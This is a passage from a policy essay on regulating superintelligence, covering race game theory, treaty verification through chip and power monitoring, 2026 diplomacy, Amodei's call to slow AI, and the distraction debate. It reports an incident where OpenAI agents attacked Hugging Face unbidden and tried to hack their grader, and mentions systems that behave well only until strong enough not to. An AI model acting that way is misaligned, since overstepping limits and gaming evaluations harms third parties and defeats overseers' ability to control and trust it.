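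In practice, restraint would involve more than two parties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. If a state has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 41%.

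Both states in the model also share the same estimate of the danger. If A puts it at 3% and B at 0.38%, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. Convincing B that the danger is real would then do more good than promising restraint. The states in the model also choose once and at the same time, whereas real governments can watch each other for years and respond.

The most important assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing state instead brings its own 3% chance of catastrophe, a state whose rival is racing gets a payoff of −3 by holding back and about −5 by joining, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. The race objection usually assumes the opposite, that a careful state lowers the danger by building superintelligence before a careless one does. If a careless rival racing alone brought a 6% risk and a careful competitor cut that to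 4%, joining would be worth −3 and staying out −6. Nobody has good evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth, and competition could also make the careful state less careful.

### What inspectors would have to find

McGinnis's *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* calls it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify that another country isn't pursuing prohibited lines of research. Research is the hardest thing to detect, but inspectors could also look for large training runs and count chips.

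An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that during real training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. A government would struggle to hide that from satellites and from anyone watching the electricity grid. But outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a data centre was training a banned model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to check how it used its chips.

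New chips are fairly easy to count, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Chips already in use are harder to count, since nobody has a complete list of them. China is also building up its own chip industry, and outsiders can't count its output without China's help.

Research on algorithms leaves the fewest traces. In about a month, four chips could supply the computing that Epoch AI gave each model in its research test. Inspectors looking for work on that scale would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Secret research could also defeat the other checks, since a hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut the number of chips needed to 290, which fit in about three dozen servers.

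MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement in November 2025 that tries to address these problems. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek's base model took, and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the banned level, so a cheat would have to hide far more chips than that. The draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its drafters admit that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

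The draft answers McGinnis's argument for large training runs but only partly for research. Earlier arms control also had trouble with activities that were hard to detect. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, which they could detect from abroad, but not underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect. The 1972 convention banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it.

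But verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the two states in the game agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to catch up, so that both get the racing payoff of 1. Even with no danger of catastrophe, cheating would be worth 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 from holding back when *d* is above one in three. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.38%, a one-in-five chance of detection would be enough. So even if McGinnis is right that verification is difficult, a treaty need not fail. This depends on catching the cheat early, which would be much harder if AI were improving itself within weeks.

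A cruder agreement would be easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post by a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Inspectors could measure this capacity without reading any code, but developers could still find better algorithms for their existing data centres.

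### The positions in autumn 2026

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump also said that the people who now warn that AI will kill everyone had made similar predictions about global warming, according to Borenstein (2026) in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just called for "responsible pacing", citing a UN science report that found a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

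Roll Call quotes Trump as saying the same day that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that his country was ahead of China "by a lot". Somebody who believes this would put the prize for racing alone far above 4. If it were 20, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice until the risk passed 17%. With no risk, inspectors would need an 89% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating, compared with one in three when the prize is 4.

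The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that competing countries have sometimes come together in the face of a powerful new technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Yoshua Bengio told the council that no member could contain the threat alone.

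When companies in a race ask governments to slow it down, their appeals are consistent with an assurance game, in which each company would gladly slow down if the others had to. But the companies give up nothing by asking, so the appeals are weak evidence of what any of them would accept in a binding agreement.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" and asked countries to promote open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that China called for shared global governance. China's two requests partly conflict, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.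 The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards.

Two days later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does little for verification because each government decides what to report.

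The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed Global Times had already dismissed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI. An editorial isn't government policy, but the suspicion is understandable. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. The game supports this argument. At a risk of 3%, racing alone is worth 1, so China would break any agreement worth less than that to it. Salib wants the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. That threat could make racing less attractive, but the deal would still have to leave China better off than racing.

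### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he couldn't see how to persuade them to stop. He thought it realistic, at most, to deny them chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, which would give democracies time to build AI a little more carefully.

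By September, Amodei wanted an AI slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

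He also said he had seen little sense in the pause some people proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Today's models are strong enough for that research, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats Amodei's essay as a reversal but calls the unilateral measures modest. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, and The Straits Times'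 *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation.

Amodei's view of China changed much less than his view of the danger. He still wants to keep chips from China, and he says any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over Chinese projects. He thinks a longer slowdown would let those projects pull ahead and then either lose control of their systems or be able to dominate democracies militarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

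If the American lead is six months, a slowdown that lasts no longer than the lead can't give researchers the year or two that Amodei says they need. The remaining time has to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that hold China back for longer, and the controls may make an agreement harder to get.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, similarly complains that Amodei inflames tensions with the country America most needs to work with. He also objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control, and that American companies are hardly careful about preventing it themselves. Both objections are fair and weaken the assumption that the rival will be the careless one, but they don't address the fear of China controlling an obedient system.

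### What a country can do alone

A country can at least reduce the danger from its own laboratories. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company, so an American law could have required better containment regardless of what China did. Such regulation matters most in the country with the strongest models, because a hostile system is most likely to appear there first.

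Some measures barely slow development. Incident reports, tested off switches and audits take little time compared with a lead of several months. Protecting models from theft helps preserve that lead, since a rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once. The objection that restraint lets rivals pull ahead therefore has almost no weight against these measures, and most current laws require little else.

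A leading country can also use part of its lead for a real slowdown in AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available for safety research matters even if AI systems end up doing most of it. But the lead is hard to measure, and a government that overestimated it could lose it by slowing down too much.

Governments can stop their own companies' models. The US government caused two of America's most capable models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for options in between. If a government can stop a model only by cutting off every customer, it may hesitate until it is too late.

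One country can also develop verification methods before any treaty exists. Evaluators could work inside American laboratories, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank employees, and learn how to confirm that a company had kept to a limit without exposing its trade secrets. Treaty inspectors could later use the same methods. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections, and that agreement would be easier to negotiate if somebody had already shown that such inspections worked.

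Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A legislature could meet that objection by passing strict limits that take effect only when a rival has adopted matching ones and inspectors can check compliance. In the game, this raises the rival's confidence without exposing the first state to the worst outcome.

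States have also tried restraining themselves before their rivals did. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985, but the United States did not, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, with no treaty and no inspections. By then the Cold War was nearly over and both leaders wanted fewer of these weapons, whereas Trump says he intends to win the AI race.

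## Effects on the regulation of present harms

Many critics of rules on superintelligence think warnings of extinction distract from people whom AI already harms, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program or a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image or video made with AI). Their objection, often called the distraction thesis, combines three claims: talk of extinction may draw public attention away from present harms, use up legislators' time and money, or lead to rules that make present harms worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because voters could worry about both dangers while a parliament with time for only one AI bill passed one about extinction.

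### Public attention

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether people who read about doomsday care less about today's risks.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items as if for the *New York Times*. Depending on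 the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms mostly held steady, though in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

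One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The third experiment was larger, and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random from each category. There, the ratings were 0.11 points higher among people who had read about existential threats, a difference that could easily be chance. The uncorrected result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a real fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

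The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of such headlines do. Rating scales also let people express strong concern about everything, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which story goes on the front page. Hoes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't establish whether institutions shift their agendas, funding and expertise.

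Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to doubt that worry about extinction crowds out other worries. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when a message mentions harms to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They say that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way.

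### Legislative time and money

In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned early that legislators might neglect present harms. He accepted that governments could in theory address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence, but thought that limited attention, resources and political capital would often force a choice. His best example was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and so largely left out the products that companies were already selling.

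O'Shaughnessy also feared that governments would move AI policy into security forums such as the G7, where civil rights groups are not represented. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* included a similar complaint about Britain's 2023 summit, that the choice of topic also decides "who gets power".

Legislatures have since passed many laws on present harms, including where they argued most about catastrophe. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, some against sexual deepfakes and unauthorised digital copies of performers. A year later he signed SB 53 and, two weeks after that, a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but in 2025 it required online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request.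 The EU put its rules on hiring software and the largest models in the same Act.

This record counts against the claim that talk of extinction stops legislators from acting on anything else, but it can't show whether they would have passed more laws without such talk. Laws on present harms can also be delayed for unrelated reasons. Colorado passed a law against AI discrimination in 2024 and postponed it the next year after businesses objected to its burdens.

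*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates three questions that critics tend to merge: whether a supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether the effect distracts anyone from present harms. For example, critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the fear. Likewise, a critic who blames talk of extinction for the absence of a privacy law has to rule out ordinary lobbying as the cause.

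### Whether safety rules can make present harms worse

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that regulating for superintelligence can hinder the regulation of present harms. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. If they are right, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than a machine takeover.

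They call a takeover "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle it. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

Critics object to nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. These include licences to build models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. With fewer suppliers, more hospitals, banks and government offices would depend on the same model, and one flaw would expose all of them. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows. If thieves leaked the restricted model, a country that had relied on secrecy would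 have few other defences. Only employees of a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, helps whether or not a customer used AI to design a virus. Software owners can find weaknesses before attackers do. The British government used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' software, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

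Narayanan and Kapoor describe many of these measures as "no regret" policies, useful whatever AI turns out to be. Examples include incident reports, transparency, whistleblower protection and government expertise. But they admit that some resilience measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. They doubt that compromise works here, because centralising control to guard against a superintelligence conflicts with spreading it to guard against powerful people.

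Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI controls with US attempts to restrict encryption software on the grounds that criminals would use it. Officials opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear inspectors can watch for enriched uranium, but that AI has no equivalent and open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so keeping dangerous abilities scarce would take ever stricter controls. They consider government tests before release and limits on chip exports fairly mild by comparison.

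#### Replies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the premise that AI will spread slowly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a profound jump in capabilities, probably within 2 to 10 years. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses would do little to prevent this, since a laboratory can use its own models for AI research as soon as it has trained them.

The events of 2026 also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a dangerously literal system would fail early, and its owners would redesign it, because it must prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before anyone had trusted them with an important job. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people noticed and corrected the fault, as their argument predicts. That answer works for systems that make visible mistakes, but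 not for a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop behaving well.

Resilience works only if people survive to repair the damage, so it can't be the only protection against extinction. It also takes effort from many organisations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes that finding a software flaw protects a service only if somebody can identify the affected systems and fix them. A small hospital may take months to do that, but an attacker with the same AI may need only hours to exploit the flaw.

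Other critics reject the label "normal technology" but support much of the same policy. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't make AI ordinary, and that its strangeness is a reason to build up defences faster. A legal scholar who reviewed *AI as Normal Technology* for Jotwell warns against using it to oppose laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs, which its argument doesn't cover.

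The division between present and future dangers may be too sharp. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a government that cannot agree on basic facts because of misinformation will handle a pandemic or an escaped AI system badly. People who fear extinction would then have their own reason to support rules on misinformation.

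Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrated power applies most strongly to bans and licences. It applies much less to current American state laws on frontier models, which mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents.

### Five instruments

Some instruments serve both aims, and others force legislators to choose.

| Instrument | Effect on present harms | Effect on loss of control | Where the aims conflict |
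|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns of harm | Gives early warning | What counts as an incident |
| Testing before release | Finds some faults | Finds dangerous abilities, if the model doesn't hide them | Which dangers get the testers' time |
| Developer liability | Compensates victims | Deters carelessness, but can't compensate for extinction | May discourage open models |
| Limits on open weights | Prevent some abuse, but concentrate power | Keep a model where its developer can stop it | Whether to spread control or centralise it |
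| Licensing of computing power | Hardly any benefit | Controls large training runs | Protects big companies from competitors |

Incident reporting comes closest to serving everyone, and the Commons business committee lists its absence among ten gaps in British AI safety. But a reporting law with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would not cover a program that wrongly stopped 10,000 families' benefits. Nor would a model that escaped and hurt nobody have to be reported under a law that counts only actual harm. A good law would cover both kinds of incident, probably with separate staff for each, so that one report of an escape isn't lost among thousands of complaints about benefits.

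Testing a model before release works well for abilities that belong to the model itself, such as skill at hacking, but discrimination depends more on how the model is used. The same model might summarise job applications fairly but rank them unfairly, and its developer can't foresee every employer's instructions. Present harms such as discrimination therefore also call for tests by the employer or bank that uses the model, which a law on frontier developers wouldn't require.

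Liability works best for present harms because there is a victim to compensate and a company to sue, though it is often hard to prove which company's decision caused the harm. If developers were liable for everything people did with the models they downloaded, they might stop releasing open models. People who fear a hostile system might welcome this, but it would leave everyone else dependent on a few suppliers.

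Limits on open weights divide even people who care only about present harms. Anyone who downloads an image generator can strip out its safeguards and make sexual deepfakes, and the developer can't recall it. But outside researchers also use open weights to look for bias that a company might prefer to hide. How much a limit reduces the risk of losing control of AI depends on how long it delays open models. If they catch up within months, software owners might have time to fix known flaws, but researchers probably wouldn't have time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

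Licensing computing power does almost nothing about present harms, because the models that cause them can be small. People have adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual deepfakes. Training its first public version took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that is about 7 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Preventing such abuse therefore gives a government no reason to license computing power, though it might consider licensing essential if it feared superintelligence.

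### When a federal law overrides the states

In the United States, most laws on present AI harms come from the states, and Congress can override them. A federal safety law could set a minimum that states may exceed, as the three main bills of 2026 would. It could also set a maximum, which, if carelessly worded, could invalidate state laws on subjects the federal law doesn't cover.

Congress came fairly close to overriding many state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters mostly wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, so the attempt can't be blamed on fear of extinction. The danger is that legislators might accept a similar override of state protections in exchange for federal safety standards. Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would also have overridden some state laws.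 The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models, a state could still forbid employers to reject applicants because of their race, since that rule applies whatever software the employer uses. But California's chatbot law might be overridden, because many chatbots run on frontier models and a company could argue that the law regulates the model. Congress could avoid this problem by overriding only state rules on the same subject as the federal law, such as plans for catastrophic risk, and by naming the kinds of state law that remain in force.

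### Two proposals in Britain

Alex Sobel has pursued both a ban on superintelligence and broader AI regulation. He introduced a bill for the ban on 8 September 2026. Six days later, the parliamentary committee he chairs, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a much broader law in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Witnesses described AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that harm Black and minority ethnic people most, flag workers for discipline without good cause, and scan faces in public. The committee found that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have less money and less chance of spotting the risk.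 British regulators also have no power to test a system before its release or to block it.

| | Superintelligence bill | Human rights committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Systems that could overpower the state | Discrimination, privacy loss and lack of redress |
| Who has duties | Mainly people who build or run the banned systems | Everyone in the supply chain, according to role and risk |
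| Method | Criminal ban | Risk levels, approval before use, and some bans |
| Form | Draft law | Recommendations to government |

The two proposals overlap more than the distraction thesis suggests. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes a passage in which the committee also proposes prohibiting very powerful AI, including superintelligence, that risks widespread and very serious harm. Its examples include "the capacity to evade effective human control". A public consultation would settle the exact list of bans. The committee thus places biased and hostile systems on the same scale, with hostile systems at the extreme end. However, a single regulator for the whole scale would need very different skills, and a crisis at one end could easily pull staff from the other.

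Parliament also spent more time on present harms. The committee's inquiry lasted over a year, with ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, while Sobel's ban has apparently not had a full debate. Parliament had already made it a crime in 2025 to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

The government's plans give the distraction thesis more support. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules on the companies with the most powerful models, but more than a year later the government had introduced no bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the human rights committee in October 2025 that the government had described the planned bill as being for "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about systems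 such as ChatGPT. Passing the bill in that form would have been a clear case of neglecting present harms in favour of future risks, but ministers never introduced it.

Spending on expertise is similarly uneven. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, while no single body coordinates the regulation of AI's other harms. Narayan, the minister for AI, opened his October statement to Parliament with deepfake fraud and tools that undress people in photographs, but the measures he announced mostly concerned cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions. They included plans for responding to serious incidents and possible reporting of near misses under a cybersecurity bill. Cyberattacks are also a present harm, so the measures reflect a preference for security over civil rights more than for the future over the present.

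In September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also told his party's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement, because a developer who copies protected work usually risks a lawsuit rather than prosecution.

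The government had two months to answer the human rights committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says it made no commitments by the deadline. In November the business committee proposed its own measures, including a duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, he mainly feared that Britain would lose access to the best models. Officials worry that a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access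 to American systems, which depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Regulating AI developers creates a real risk that they will withhold their models from Britain. American companies still sell their models in the European Union, which already imposes duties on frontier developers, but Britain is a smaller market and has less bargaining power. The risk is much smaller with rules for organisations that use AI in Britain. A company in California has little reason to withhold a model because a British employer must tell job applicants that software is assessing them.
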